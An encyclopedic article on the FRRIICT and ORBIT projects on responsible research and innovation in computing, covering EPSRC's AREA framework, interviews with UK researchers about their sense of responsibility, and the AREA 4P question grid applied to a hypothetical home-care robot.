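# Marina Jirotka's Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT and the ORBIT observatory

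## Responsible innovation in UK research funding and the start of the project

FRRIICT, the "Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT", was a British research project on how computing researchers think about the social consequences of their work. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded it. The EPSRC distributes public money in the UK for research in information and communications technology (ICT), its name for computing, networks, robotics, artificial intelligence and related fields. Marina Jirotka, who led the project from 2011, was then Reader in Requirements Engineering at the University of Oxford and later became a professor in its Department of Computer Science. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system's users need. Bernd Stahl, of the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De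 Montfort University in Leicester, was the co-investigator, and Grace Eden, a researcher in Oxford's computer science department, worked with them. The team interviewed researchers and funders and built a framework of questions for research teams. A second EPSRC project followed, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (ORBIT). According to the University of Oxford's *ORBIT* page, it began on 24 January 2017 and offered training, policy advice, consultancy and project assessment. ORBIT is now a not-for-profit company.

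Both projects apply an approach called responsible research and innovation, or RRI. Its aim is for researchers, funders and the public to consider together the purposes and social effects of research while there is still time to change it.

### From nanotechnology to a general policy

Responsible innovation began outside computing. Eden, Jirotka and Stahl, in *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), trace it to two documents about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. One is the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), in which the U.S. Congress told the national nanotechnology programme to consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" while the technology was still in development. The programme had to fund research on those concerns, make its interdisciplinary centres work on them,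 and hold regular public discussions such as citizens' panels. Its managers had to consider the public's suggestions but did not have to follow them. Congress also ordered a study of what "responsible development" would require, which was to include self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence among its subjects.

The other document is the European Commission's *Towards a European strategy for nanotechnology* (2004). Most of it concerns money and competitiveness, and the Commission wanted European public investment in the field to at least triple by 2010. But it also wanted researchers to take account of society "at an early stage", and it called for dialogue with the public, partly because it thought this would focus attention on real concerns rather than "science fiction" scenarios. Some of the topics Congress wanted studied might well have fallen into the second category.

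René von Schomberg, an official in the Commission's research directorate, gave one of the first definitions of RRI in a Commission volume he edited, *Towards responsible research and innovation in the information and communication technologies* (2011). Computing was therefore part of the discussion almost as soon as RRI had a name. He defined RRI as a transparent, interactive process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other". Both are concerned with whether an innovation, and the process that leads to it, is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

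Requiring products to be desirable demands more than current regulation does. *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (von Schomberg, 2013) starts from the fact that governments already check whether products are acceptable. A manufacturer must show that a product is safe, works and is of adequate quality, and is legally accountable for harm, but nobody has a matching duty to show that the product is beneficial. People take sales as proof that a product was worth having, and governments defend research budgets with forecasts of growth and jobs that would be the same whichever technologies resulted. Von Schomberg therefore asks whether a society can define the "right impacts" of research and steer towards them. He proposes judging impacts against the aims in the Treaty on European Union, because member states have agreed to them democratically. This gives the idea legitimacy but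 leaves the hard choices open, because the treaty lists competitiveness and growth alongside social justice and environmental protection without ranking them.

Von Schomberg conceded that RRI had no agreed definition, and its supporters wanted it for different reasons. Eden and colleagues report that the Commission argued for including RRI in Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014, because unforeseen public worries might stop a new technology from being developed or used. On that argument, consulting people early is a way to get technology accepted. Eden and colleagues put more weight on democratic accountability, which requires those who propose research to justify it, including its bad effects, to the people it will affect. A research team could follow the same procedure for either reason, and the difference would show only if the public said no.

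### EPSRC's four steps

Responsible innovation in UK research funding began with a small experiment in 2009, when EPSRC was preparing a call for proposals on using nanoscience to capture carbon dioxide. Richard Owen, an academic adviser, helped it add a requirement that applicants submit a register of possible environmental, health and societal risks, estimate the uncertainty of each, and name the team member who would manage it. Most applicants only filled in the register, though some also proposed public engagement or a life-cycle analysis. None discussed what the research was for.

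The early funding was modest. According to *Responsible Innovation*, an impact case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, the pilot was funded at £37,000 and a follow-up grant from the Economic and Social Research Council for a general framework was worth £54,586. The follow-up led to the best-known academic statement of the approach, by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013). *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* names four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking through what might follow from the research. Reflexivity means examining one's own aims and assumptions. Inclusion means bringing in the public and others with a stake, and responsiveness means being able to change course as a result. The three developed these dimensions partly through a live project on cooling the climate by reflecting sunlight, where they tried "stage-gating", in which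 an independent panel reviews a project at set points and advises the funder whether it should continue, change or stop.

EPSRC adopted the scheme in October 2013 and turned the four nouns into the verbs anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA). The wording below comes from EPSRC's *Framework for responsible innovation*, which the council last updated in January 2026. Eden and colleagues give the example of software that interprets video footage of an emergency so that rescue services can respond faster.

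Anticipating means describing and analysing the effects that might arise, intended or not. EPSRC tells researchers to explore possibilities that might otherwise go undiscussed, but "Do not seek to predict". Like Eden and colleagues, the software team would ask what happens if the system misreads part of a scene and a person or another machine acts on the mistake.

Reflecting means examining the purposes and motives of the work, along with its uncertainties, blind spots and assumptions. Team members may think of automated reasoning as a scientific puzzle, while their funder is paying for it to improve rescues. Noticing this difference might lead them to ask whether speed is really what rescue services lack, or whether the team has assumed so because software can provide it.

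Engaging means opening those questions to wider debate. Here that could mean discussing them with paramedics, control-room staff, and people who might one day be filmed while injured. The last group has the most at stake but is harder to recruit.

Acting means letting the answers from the other three steps influence the direction of the research. If paramedics say that a confident wrong answer is worse than none, the team could design the software to mark the parts of a scene it cannot interpret, and leave treatment decisions to a person.

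EPSRC "does not wish to be prescriptive" about the form the steps take. It accepts that detailed consideration may be premature or unwarranted in some research, but says it may require an RRI approach in other areas. It expects researchers to report concerns to the council and to their own institutions, and universities to help them build the necessary skills. It also invites applicants to request money for such work within their grants. The text contains no minimum standard and no penalty. That suits a funder whose grants range from pure theory to robotics, but it gives a computer scientist little idea of what would count as completing the four steps.

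### The Collingridge dilemma

EPSRC's warning against prediction reflects the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, its makers can change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested, users have formed habits and other systems depend on the technology, so change is slow and expensive.

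*Researching Responsible Innovation in ICT*, the University of Oxford's announcement of FRRIICT, noted that almost 30 million people in the UK had signed up for Facebook and routinely shared information about themselves there, while the law struggled to keep up. By then the privacy problem was easy to see. A few years earlier, a handful of programmers could have changed such a site's default privacy settings in an afternoon, had they known that it would matter.

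AREA can widen the range of effects a team considers while the design is still easy to change, and commit the team to revisiting them. It does not resolve the dilemma, because discussion cannot predict the future. How much it achieves depends on whether the people considering those effects can still change anything. A university group can redesign its own prototype, but it has far less say over the company that buys the idea five years later.

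### Ethics approval, codes and computer ethics

Computing was hardly without ethics in 2011, and it is fair to ask what RRI added.

Universities already required ethics approval for research involving people. A committee reviews how the study will be conducted, usually before it starts, and checks that participants have consented and that their data are secure. A team developing face recognition could meet these requirements with fifty willing volunteers, and the committee might never discuss how police would use the technology. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (Jirotka et al., 2017) describes a growing recognition that ethics review in ICT may miss such wider consequences.

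Professional codes commit members of bodies such as the IEEE, an international engineering association, to certain principles in their daily work. Eden and colleagues say that RRI is not meant to be another code. A code applies to the individual practitioner, but some of the most important decisions in research are not made by any individual engineer. RRI covers the whole path of a piece of research, from the funder's choice of themes and the writing of proposals ("upstream"), through the project itself ("midstream"), to turning results into products ("downstream").

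Computer ethics, the academic study of moral questions raised by computing, is the field closest to RRI. It has its own journals, conferences and institutes, including Stahl's centre at De Montfort. Stahl's place in the field lends some weight to the criticism he makes with Eden and Jirotka that computer ethics has analysed the issues in depth but had little impact on public discussion or policy. They offer RRI as a practical successor, aimed at how institutions govern research. The same criticism could apply to RRI, and only evidence from its use can show whether it changes practice.

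Jirotka and colleagues make a milder claim in the 2017 article. They present RRI as a way to link ethics review, codes, participatory design (in which future users help to design a system) and other approaches. They also list its weaknesses: research does not proceed in a straight line from idea to product, people in a democracy disagree about what is desirable, organisers can misuse public engagement for their own ends, and RRI carries values of its own, so introducing it may start power struggles.

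### Why computing might need its own version

EPSRC wrote AREA for every subject it funds. Eden and colleagues give three reasons why computing is a special case, all drawn from earlier writing on computer ethics and technology.

They call computing "malleable" because a computer can carry out almost any task that consists of logical operations on inputs and outputs, which makes its uses and misuses unusually hard to foresee. Von Schomberg gives the example of Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor sold for home video games. Surgeons went on to use it in keyhole operations, which Microsoft had not foreseen. "The problem of the many hands" is that so many people contribute to a large system that it is often impossible to trace a consequence to any one researcher or developer. "Convergence", the merging of technologies with one another, blurs the boundaries between systems and may leave people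 less free to choose which ones they adopt.

Malleability is the strongest of these. Aircraft and medicines are also the work of many hands, and convergence, as Eden and colleagues describe it, includes nanotechnology and biotechnology as well as computing. They note that scholars still disagree about whether computing raises new kinds of ethical problems. But there was also a practical reason for a separate framework, which does not depend on settling that disagreement. Researchers in fields such as synthetic biology and climate engineering had been through public controversy and had some practice in debating their aims with outsiders. Much of computing had not, except mainly over privacy. Meanwhile, the Commission was considering RRI as a criterion for Horizon 2020 grants, so people designing robots or surveillance systems might soon have to answer questions their training had not prepared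 them for.

### The FRRIICT project

Jirotka and Stahl decided to find out first what those people already thought. Horizon's *Framework for Responsible Research & Innovation in ICT*, a page by one of the project's partners, gives three aims:

- to understand in depth the ethical issues and dilemmas that ICT researchers meet in their work;
- to provide recommendations and good practice for EPSRC and the research community to adopt;
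- to create a self-sustaining "ICT Observatory", a community website with access to everything the project produced.

The second and third aims depended on the first. Jirotka said at the launch that the research would give the first comprehensive summary of ethical challenges in the ICT community and how people resolved them. The team planned to interview a representative cross-section of that community, starting with participants in the event "The Next Decade", and to build a network of interested researchers.

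Three Digital Economy hubs, Horizon, dot.rural and SIDE, joined Oxford and De Montfort as partners. These hubs were research centres for digital technology in society. Besides the interview study, the observatory and the framework, the University of Oxford lists workshops, detailed case studies from across ICT and a series of calls for proposals among the project's activities.

The grant, EP/J000019/1, was worth £397,173 and ran from September 2011 to March 2014, according to the official record. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body to which EPSRC now belongs, lists it in its entry for *The Oxford e-Social Science (OeSS) Project* as further funding that followed from that project. The OeSS researchers had studied the spread of digital methods such as big data through the sciences, and they concluded that there was more enthusiasm for these methods than attention to their social, ethical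 and legal risks. FRRIICT raised the same concern with the people who build the technology.

FRRIICT started while Owen and colleagues were still drafting their general framework, and Eden and colleagues completed the interview study in 2012, the year before EPSRC published AREA. The results therefore reflect how researchers described their responsibilities before their main funder had told them what it expected.

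## What UK computing researchers said about their responsibility

In 2012 the FRRIICT team held 67 interviews about professional responsibility in computing. Forty-eight were with UK academics in computer science and related fields, from doctoral students to professors. Eleven were with staff of funding bodies, including managers of EPSRC's ICT portfolio. The other eight were with three people from companies, three from professional bodies and two from non-governmental organisations.

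Eden and colleagues wanted to know how people notice, discuss and settle social and ethical problems in their projects, and how funders set long-term strategy. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and were semi-structured, so the interviewer brought a list of topics but could follow up on whatever came up. The team recorded and transcribed them, then used thematic analysis, labelling each passage by the idea it expressed and looking for ideas that recurred across interviews.

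They wanted an overview of computing, from databases to artificial intelligence, although concentrating on two to four research areas would have told them more about each. They also hoped that the interviews would spread the word about RRI and start the interviewees thinking about their own practice. The published findings concentrate on human-robot interaction, computer vision and ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday objects and places), but include quotes from people in other fields.

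In a later article for BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues give the number of ICT researchers as 45 and do not explain the difference. Perhaps three of the 48 academics worked in the "related" fields, but that is a guess.

### Public benefit and the public

Researchers and funders agreed that ICT research contributes to the public good. "These are here for public good," one portfolio manager said of the funding programmes. Grant applicants make that case by describing the research's "impact", meaning who might benefit, how, and how the team will work with them. Nobody asked applicants about long-term harm, so a team proposing cameras that recognise faces could list shops and police forces as beneficiaries without discussing how the cameras might harm passers-by.

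Both groups also distrusted the idea of giving the public a say in funding. One funder objected to putting members of the public on peer review panels, calling it ridiculous to expect them to judge whether a piece of research would ever affect their lives, "because I barely understand [it] sometimes". The same funder saw a role for the public in high-level strategy. This position is more reasonable than general distrust, because someone who cannot assess an algorithm may still have a view on how much public money should go to surveillance.

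Some researchers already worked closely with outsiders. The director of one research unit described one-day workshops where researchers offered ideas and users said what they needed or lacked. Eden and colleagues see these workshops as a model for discussing more fundamental research, with people considering possible outcomes instead of a prototype. However, the workshops began with what the available technology could do. A funder that asks the public which technologies to pay for is asking an earlier question, and users of a particular system are not obviously the right people to answer it.

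### "I don't think I've come across an unethical scientist"

Like many interviewees, one doctoral student in artificial intelligence believed that researchers are ethical by nature. The student thought that when research causes problems, it is probably because nobody considered the possibility. The student meant this as a defence, but it is close to the argument for RRI, because if harm comes mainly from things nobody thought of, good character will not prevent it.

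Interviewees tended to list reproducible experiments, laboratory safety, data protection and informed consent as their responsibilities. Like ethics approval, these concern how a team carries out its research rather than what others later do with the results. Beyond these, many researchers and funders struggled to name negative consequences that ICT research might have.

The researchers reported many dilemmas. Some were uneasy about helping to create a surveillance society or building systems that take people's jobs. Others wondered how much to tell players about what a game records when it monitors their bodies. Roboticists described debates over whether patients should be able to switch off the robots that assist them. Several researchers had decided which kinds of military research they would accept, and some worried about the welfare of insects used in robotics. A professor of distributed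 systems said that anyone writing software to change a community's behaviour should understand what the change will mean.

Eden and colleagues noticed that many interviewees resisted the questions at first. Towards the end, some acknowledged that nobody had ever asked them such things. If so, part of what looked like indifference was lack of practice, and an hour's conversation was enough to bring out concerns that people already had. The interviews could not show whether people later acted on those concerns.

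Another objection, from a professor of cybersecurity, was that if a British project were judged unethical and stopped, people elsewhere would carry on with the same work. In cybersecurity, falling behind could also affect national security. Eden and colleagues reply that funders decide which research to support after comparing it with work in other countries, so funders may be at least as responsible for its direction as the researchers are. This spreads the responsibility more fairly but does not answer the objection, because funders face the same foreign competitors. A better reply is that stopping is rarely the only choice. For example, a team building software to detect network intruders can decide how much private traffic the software keeps, whatever a rival laboratory does.

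### Waiting for obvious risks

One postdoctoral researcher had worked on a robot that could throw a ball six metres, up from one metre in earlier versions. The researcher saw no moral value in this, only performance, and said, "How you use that performance is not our part I think."

The project studied impedance, roughly how strongly an arm resists when something pushes against it. People constantly adjust theirs, stiffening an arm to hold a door against the wind and relaxing it to catch an egg. The project studied how they do this in order to give robots the same control. Eden and colleagues point out that robots which move more freely will affect the people around them at home, at work, in public places and in war. The research is more closely connected to those effects than the throwing distance suggests, because impedance also helps determine how hard a robot's arm hits someone who gets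 in its way. The team could have discussed that without forecasting the market for robots.

Interviewees gave two reasons for not trying to anticipate the consequences of their work. Those doing fundamental research said that consequences become visible only once somebody uses the technology in a particular setting. Those closer to applications said that companies and users might adapt it in ways nobody foresaw. Even a professor of human-robot interaction, who was studying how a robot in the home should approach people and hand them things, thought it would be dishonest to promise that the work would never have bad consequences: "You can never predict." Researchers in both groups would decide against a line of research because of a risk only if that risk was obvious.

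Eden and colleagues attribute this to a difference in method, since scientists are used to deciding on evidence and a story about the future is not evidence. This partly misunderstands RRI, which asks people to explore possible futures without claiming to predict which will happen. But a team can imagine many bad futures for a robot arm, and it still needs a reason to redesign its work around one of them rather than the others. Eden and colleagues recommend that everyone with a stake in the research help to write the questions behind the scenarios. That should produce better scenarios, but it does not settle which ones deserve the most effort. Waiting until that is clear brings back the Collingridge dilemma, because by then the technology may be too well established to change.

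What counts as obvious also varies from person to person. A professor of microelectronics said "I specify what I want on the chip" and felt no responsibility for how manufacturers make it. A professor of mobile computing, whose devices depend on such chips, talked about the limited supply of precious metals and blamed "the great throwaway society". This professor saw finding other materials as a research problem for the field. If two senior people can disagree this much about a physical shortage, obviousness is a poor test of which risks need attention.

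Some researchers also implied, and others said outright, that describing possible harms in a proposal might lose them the grant. Eden and colleagues suggest discussing these harms in public but leaving them out of proposals, though they admit that supporters of formal rules might object. The objection would be reasonable, because reviewers would then award the money without reading about the risks. The incentive also exists outside Britain. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities. One said that applicants may misrepresent the impact of their work, since it "is typically framed in a positive light rather than a negative light".

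### Fundamental and applied research

The distinction that funders and researchers drew most consistently was between fundamental and applied work. Fundamental research establishes principles and tests them by experiment. It typically produces a demonstrator, which shows that an idea could be useful, perhaps many years before anyone sells it. Applied research puts the principles to practical use and typically produces a prototype, a working system that a company could turn into a product fairly soon.

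Many interviewees used this distinction to decide whether social consequences were their concern. "To be perfectly honest, it's not something I think about," said a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The researcher considered their projects, with perhaps one exception, to be basic research that would have no immediate impact on society. This view was common at the time and may have been correct about those projects. But basic research can come to affect daily life well within one career. Natural language processing produced large language models, which have spread rapidly into education, work and politics, as Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) observe in *Method, Mind, and Morality*.

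The distinction between basic and applied research was also less clear in practice. Most interviewees in computer science departments described their projects as a mixture of the two. "Anything in [computer] vision is applied; it's the underlying mathematics that's basic," said a professor of machine vision. But when the conversation turned to social responsibility, many described their work as fundamental and therefore outside it. The same researchers and funders accepted that even basic research receives public money because it may one day benefit society or the economy. It is hard to see why possible harms should be considered only at the end if possible benefits count from the beginning. Eden and colleagues cite Calvert (2006), who showed that scientists use the distinction to protect their status and autonomy and to keep outside critics away.

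Eden and colleagues may read too much into some of the answers. A professor building an electronic model of the brain, one neuron at a time, said that success would mean a computer that filled a large hall, used megawatts of power and could not possibly fit on a mobile robot. They suggest that such a statement could be a way to play down the technology's effects and calm people's fears, but it could also have been an honest engineering estimate.

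Letting responsibility vary with distance from use makes some sense. A person proving a theorem about algorithms has less to anticipate than a person putting a robot in a pensioner's kitchen, and EPSRC's own policy accepts that detailed consideration can be premature. It is a problem when researchers decide for themselves that having less responsibility means having none. Applied colleagues then have to make technologies acceptable after others have already settled their most important features.

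The applied researchers may not have done as much better as Eden and colleagues imply. They say these researchers kept social consequences "at the forefront", and illustrate this with someone in ubiquitous computing who wanted to make computers "fit into the background like furniture". That aim concerns people's convenience rather than what happens to their privacy when nobody notices the computer in the room. The professor of human-robot interaction likewise asked mostly what people would accept.

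In a later study, Do and colleagues deliberately recruited people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. All 20 said that considering unintended consequences was important, and 18 recalled at least one case in which their own work had had unintended consequences, but none considered them proactively. Several thought well-intentioned research was unlikely to do much harm, and nearly all thought their technology was too early in its development to need that scrutiny. So applied researchers can also put off considering consequences, on the grounds that their prototype is not yet a product.

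The contrast between basic and applied researchers still appears in *REFLECTing SPERET* (Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues, 2025), which asked 20 people who work with eye tracking, the recording of where a person looks, to answer questions about their projects on paper. One basic researcher dismissed the question about misuse with "There is no 'system'". Applied researchers engaged more readily with risks such as security breaches. The group was small and included eight master's students. All had come to a workshop on privacy and ethics, which makes the dismissive answers more striking.

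### Treating responsibility as a "problem space"

Eden and colleagues presented their findings at an information science conference, and much of their advice is for requirements engineers. They propose that computing researchers treat responsibility as a "problem space" to investigate and design for, like any other engineering problem. Their model is "privacy by design", in which developers imagine how someone might misuse a system's data, then change the system to reduce the danger, for instance by collecting less. People who resent being questioned about their ethics may be happy to look for faults in a design.

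The change of wording has a drawback. Engineers look for solutions, but some of the questions in RRI are about whether to build a technology at all. A team asked to fix the privacy problems of a surveillance system will probably make it more private without asking whether it should be built.

For the practical work Eden and colleagues recommend three existing techniques, each of which they introduce in response to something interviewees said.

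Socio-technical integration research (STIR) is meant for people who assume they are already responsible. A social scientist or humanities scholar usually joins a laboratory for about twelve weeks and regularly takes researchers through four headings: opportunity, considerations, alternatives and outcomes. With the robotics team, the opportunity might be the choice of a new motor. The visitor would ask what affects that choice, what else the team could do, and what would follow from each option. At first the engineers might mention only throwing distance, but after a few weeks of the same questions they might bring up the safety of bystanders themselves, early enough to choose a different motor. The researchers decide whether to change direction.

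After discussing the ball-throwing robot, Eden and colleagues propose stage-gating, which takes some of that control away because an independent panel advises the funder. Stilgoe and colleagues tried it on SPICE, a climate-engineering project that planned a trial with a balloon. The panel of natural scientists, engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group applied five criteria. It found that the team had met the two on safety and compliance with regulations. The team needed to do more on the other three, which were to explain the trial's purpose clearly, to describe future uses and keep them under review, and to have a way of finding out what the public thought. EPSRC postponed the trial, and the balloon never flew.

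Another impact case study for the REF, *Governing science and technology responsibly*, credits the responsible-innovation framework with the trial's withdrawal. Universities write these case studies to demonstrate their influence, so this one may give the framework too much credit. Still, SPICE shows that a panel can hold up a project that is safe and legal. A robot that throws balls in a laboratory would presumably also be safe and legal, so a panel would have something to discuss only if its criteria included future use.

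Constructive technology assessment (CTA) is proposed for researchers who fear blame or the loss of a grant. It developed mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip) describes it as shifting attention from judging a technology's impacts to broadening how people design, develop and introduce it. In practice, this means involving new participants early. *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot, 2001) extends this to involving all interested parties throughout the design. They might work through scenarios in which companies, regulators and users respond to one another's decisions.

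CTA appeals to Eden and colleagues because it examines institutions rather than individuals. The microelectronics professor could discuss toxic waste from chip factories with manufacturers and other researchers without having to defend a personal record. People may well speak more freely this way, but they may also find it easier to conclude, as the professor already had, that the problem belongs to the industry.

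Eden and colleagues suggested that requirements engineers try all three techniques. The interviews could show why a computing team might need one of them, but not whether it would work for that team.

### How much the interviews can support

Eden and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They give no counts for individual views, only words such as "many" and "most", so a reader cannot tell whether 25 or 45 of the 48 academics thought researchers were already responsible. They say the contrast between fundamental and applied researchers reflects what the majority of each group told them, but they don't say how many people were in each group. They offered the study as a baseline, but anyone who repeated the interviews would have no earlier figures to compare with the new ones.

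The 48 academics were spread over so many fields and career stages that there can have been only a few in each. The postdoctoral researcher with the ball-throwing robot and the professor of human-robot interaction differed in seniority as well as subject, and either difference might explain their different answers. All the academics worked in the UK, where a single council funded much of their research. The interviewers favoured RRI, and promoting it was one of their aims. That could have made interviewees defensive at the start or agreeable by the end, and it may have influenced which remarks seemed worth quoting. The quotations are good evidence that some British computing researchers reasoned in these ways in 2012, but weak evidence of how common each way of reasoning was.

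*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries, which covered some of the same questions. Two thirds agreed that creators of AI systems should have to answer for those systems' effects in the world. This surprised the survey team and looks like a change from the postdoctoral researcher's "not our part". The change may be smaller than it looks, because researchers who do not feel like "creators" can easily agree that creators are responsible. When the survey asked what worried people most, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned misuse or careless use by others. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", with scientists responsible for research and society for its uses. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions,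 values, voices* (2025), found that researchers wanted the public involved downstream rather than upstream, much as the British interviewees had. The response rate was 7.6%, and people interested in these questions were probably more likely to reply. Only about a tenth of those who gave a country worked in the UK, so the survey cannot show whether the people Eden and colleagues interviewed have changed their minds.

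## The framework built from the interviews and its use in projects

In the FRRIICT interviews, people in computing research asked for more detailed guidance on how to work responsibly, as Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues report in their BCS article. EPSRC's four verbs describe what a team should do, but not which parts of a project to apply them to. In *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, Jirotka, Stahl and Eden, with Barbara Grimpe and Mark Hartswood, therefore add four nouns, the "4 Ps": product, process, people and purpose. They call the result AREA Plus, which was later renamed the AREA 4P framework.

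### From the interviews to the four Ps

ORBIT's *RRI Foundation Course Participant Handbook* (2020), written for people on its one-day course, defines each P. Jirotka and colleagues link each P to a concern from the interviews.

Product means whatever the research produces, including services, and the consequences of people using or misusing it. The concern is that computing is malleable, which makes those uses hard to foresee.

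Process means how the team does the work, from preparing a study to storing the data and dealing with participants. The concern here is speed, or the "rhythm of ICT", because a programmer can release software that spreads around the world the same day with little or no oversight.

The "people" heading covers researchers and those affected by their research. It includes the problem of many hands, which Jirotka and colleagues think is worse in open-source projects, where the work crosses organisational boundaries. Specialists from different disciplines may also lack a common language.

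Purpose means the reason for doing the research at all. Convergence is a concern here because it makes it harder to say what any one system is for.

The published grid in ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* pairs some of these differently, with malleability under purpose and the pervasiveness of computing under product. This is arguably better, because if a computer can do almost anything, its purpose is not evident from the machine and somebody has to state it. But that two of the four concerns could change places suggests that the headings do not depend much on them. Jirotka and colleagues also summarise EPSRC's "reflect" step as covering "motivations, processes and products", which are three of the four Ps under slightly different names. The interviews seem to have contributed more to justifying the headings than to choosing them.

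The framework is least suited to the speed at which software can spread. The prompts in its process column cover topics such as laboratory safety, consent, data management and advisory boards, but none covers what a team should check before releasing code that could have a million users within days.

Jirotka and colleagues accept the scepticism of interviewees who said that prediction was impossible, but reject the conclusion that the social future of a technology lies outside computer science. The field has produced visions, promises and hype for decades, mostly without examining them, and those visions have steered research towards some futures and away from others. Researchers in ubiquitous computing, for instance, already use "envisioning" techniques. A team that describes the home of 2040 in a grant proposal is already doing some anticipation, and Jirotka and colleagues invite researchers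 to do more of it, and more critically.

### The sixteen cells

Crossing the verbs with the nouns gives sixteen cells. Most contain several questions, and this table shows one from each, keeping close to ORBIT's wording.

| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticipate** | Is the planned research methodology acceptable? | Will the products be socially desirable? | Why should this research be undertaken? | Have we included the right stakeholders? |
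| **Reflect** | Which mechanisms are used to reflect on process? | What might be the potential use? | Is the research controversial? | Who will take responsibility if things go wrong? |
| **Engage** | How to engage a wide group of stakeholders? | What are the viewpoints of a wide group of stakeholders? | Is the research agenda acceptable? | For whom is the research done? |
| **Act** | What would make the project's structure more flexible? | What would make the product socially desirable? | How can the team make sure that the "implied future" is a desirable one? | Who matters? |

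Jirotka and colleagues call these "scaffolding questions". Most of them have prompts, such as "misuse cases" or "blind spots", and ORBIT's *Area 4P Framework* explains many of the prompts in a short paragraph each. A misuse case, for example, describes how somebody could use the product for harm, such as surveillance. The team first scans the whole grid, then opens the cells that matter to its project. ORBIT expects many of the questions to be irrelevant to any given reader.

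Some techniques that Eden and colleagues recommended after the interviews reappear in the framework. Stage-gating is a prompt under "reflect" and "process", next to placing a social scientist in the laboratory. The first three rows also have second labels (opportunities, considerations, alternatives) that match the headings a STIR visitor works through.

The prompts are more useful in some cells than in others. The cells on engaging people about the purpose of research have only one prompt, "public engagement mechanisms", repeated under each question, even though the interviewees trusted such engagement least and many had no experience of it. Much of the bottom row is outside a research team's control. A doctoral student cannot set up an ethics committee that understands computing or make funders consider reflection on the purpose of research when they award money. Those prompts make more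 sense for universities and funders, for whom ORBIT has separate guidelines.

### Artificial intelligence and a care robot

Jirotka and colleagues open with the example of AI. They mention headlines about an existential threat to humankind, then turn to changes they consider more prosaic but that people already feel strongly, above all in work. Digital systems increasingly affect how work is allocated, assessed and paid, which raises questions about whose interests they serve and how to make them accountable. After that, they treat AI as one field among many, alongside photonics and signal processing, and the grid has no question specific to it. ORBIT explains "Who is in control?" as a question about which groups influence the research, so a team worried about controlling the machine would have to add its own question.

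An emotion-responsive robot for home care illustrates how the grid might be used. In *The empathic care robot*, Stahl, McBride and colleagues (2014) used a fictional robot of this kind to explore ethical problems. In *Responsible Research in IT*, Nulli, Stahl and colleagues (2018) describe robots that infer a person's mood from signals such as heartbeat, posture and tone of voice. The researchers ask who could see the data, what would happen if owners treated the robot as a human being, and whether it should appear male or female.

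Suppose a university team is building such a robot for older people who live alone. It chats when its owner seems low and alerts a relative when the owner seems distressed.

Purpose is a sensible place to start, because the answers could make the other columns unnecessary. The team wants to relieve loneliness. The council that may buy the robots wants to pay for fewer home visits, which for some owners are the main human contact of the day. Asking whether the "implied future" is desirable therefore means asking whether anyone wants a future with the robot and without the visits. The team could ask older people this before it builds anything, and they might say they would prefer a longer visit.

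If the team goes ahead, it considers misuse under the product column. A record of when somebody feels lonely would be valuable to a dishonest salesperson, or to a relative in a dispute over money. Another concern is blind spots, since Parkinson's disease can flatten a person's voice, and the robot might mistake this for sadness or miss real distress. In response to the prompt "privacy by design", the team could change the robot to analyse speech on the spot and keep no recordings.

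Under process, an ethics committee would check that owners had consented, but it might not ask about a visiting neighbour who talks about her divorce in front of the microphone. The team could also set a stage gate between the laboratory and the first real home to decide whether the error rate is low enough to continue.

The people column includes care workers, whose jobs would change, and the daughter, who stops phoning every evening because the robot is supposed to alert her if anything is wrong. If the robot fails to alert her, responsibility could fall on the team, the manufacturer, the council or the daughter. Finding out what happened would require a record of what the robot heard, which the team has just decided not to keep.

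The grid helps teams notice this conflict between privacy and accountability, which they could easily miss if they worked on one issue at a time, but it does not help them resolve it.

### Whether the framework can tell a team to stop

The robot team would also face the weaknesses of RRI that Jirotka and colleagues concede. Answers written in the first month may describe a robot that the team never builds. Older people might welcome something that care workers reject, and the organisers might invite only the older people to a workshop.

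Jirotka and colleagues reply that RRI cannot "establish universal definitions of what counts as responsible". They describe it as a process that depends on context and makes people more sensitive to one another's needs. The questions are meant to "open up" expert discussion. They accept that designers must eventually close that discussion, since every product results from countless decisions, but they want those decisions to leave room for alternatives. They cite RRI indicators drawn up for the European Commission by people who also expected each field to rework them. They say the framework "cannot perform miracles" and should itself stay open to challenge.

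There is a good case against setting a fixed standard. No single threshold would suit both a care robot and a new optical fibre, and fixed standards encourage people to do the minimum, as most of EPSRC's carbon-capture applicants did with their risk register.

The drawback becomes clear when a project may be a bad idea. A few of the questions leave room for abandoning it. "Why should this research be undertaken?" is one, and ORBIT's handbook adds "Is this research required at all?" It also suggests asking whether the foreseeable harm is in proportion to the intended results. But a team could answer "yes, because loneliness is a serious problem" and move on, since no answer counts as a failure. The questions in the bottom row, where the team is supposed to act, are about how to ensure that the product and the future it implies are desirable, which assumes that this is possible.

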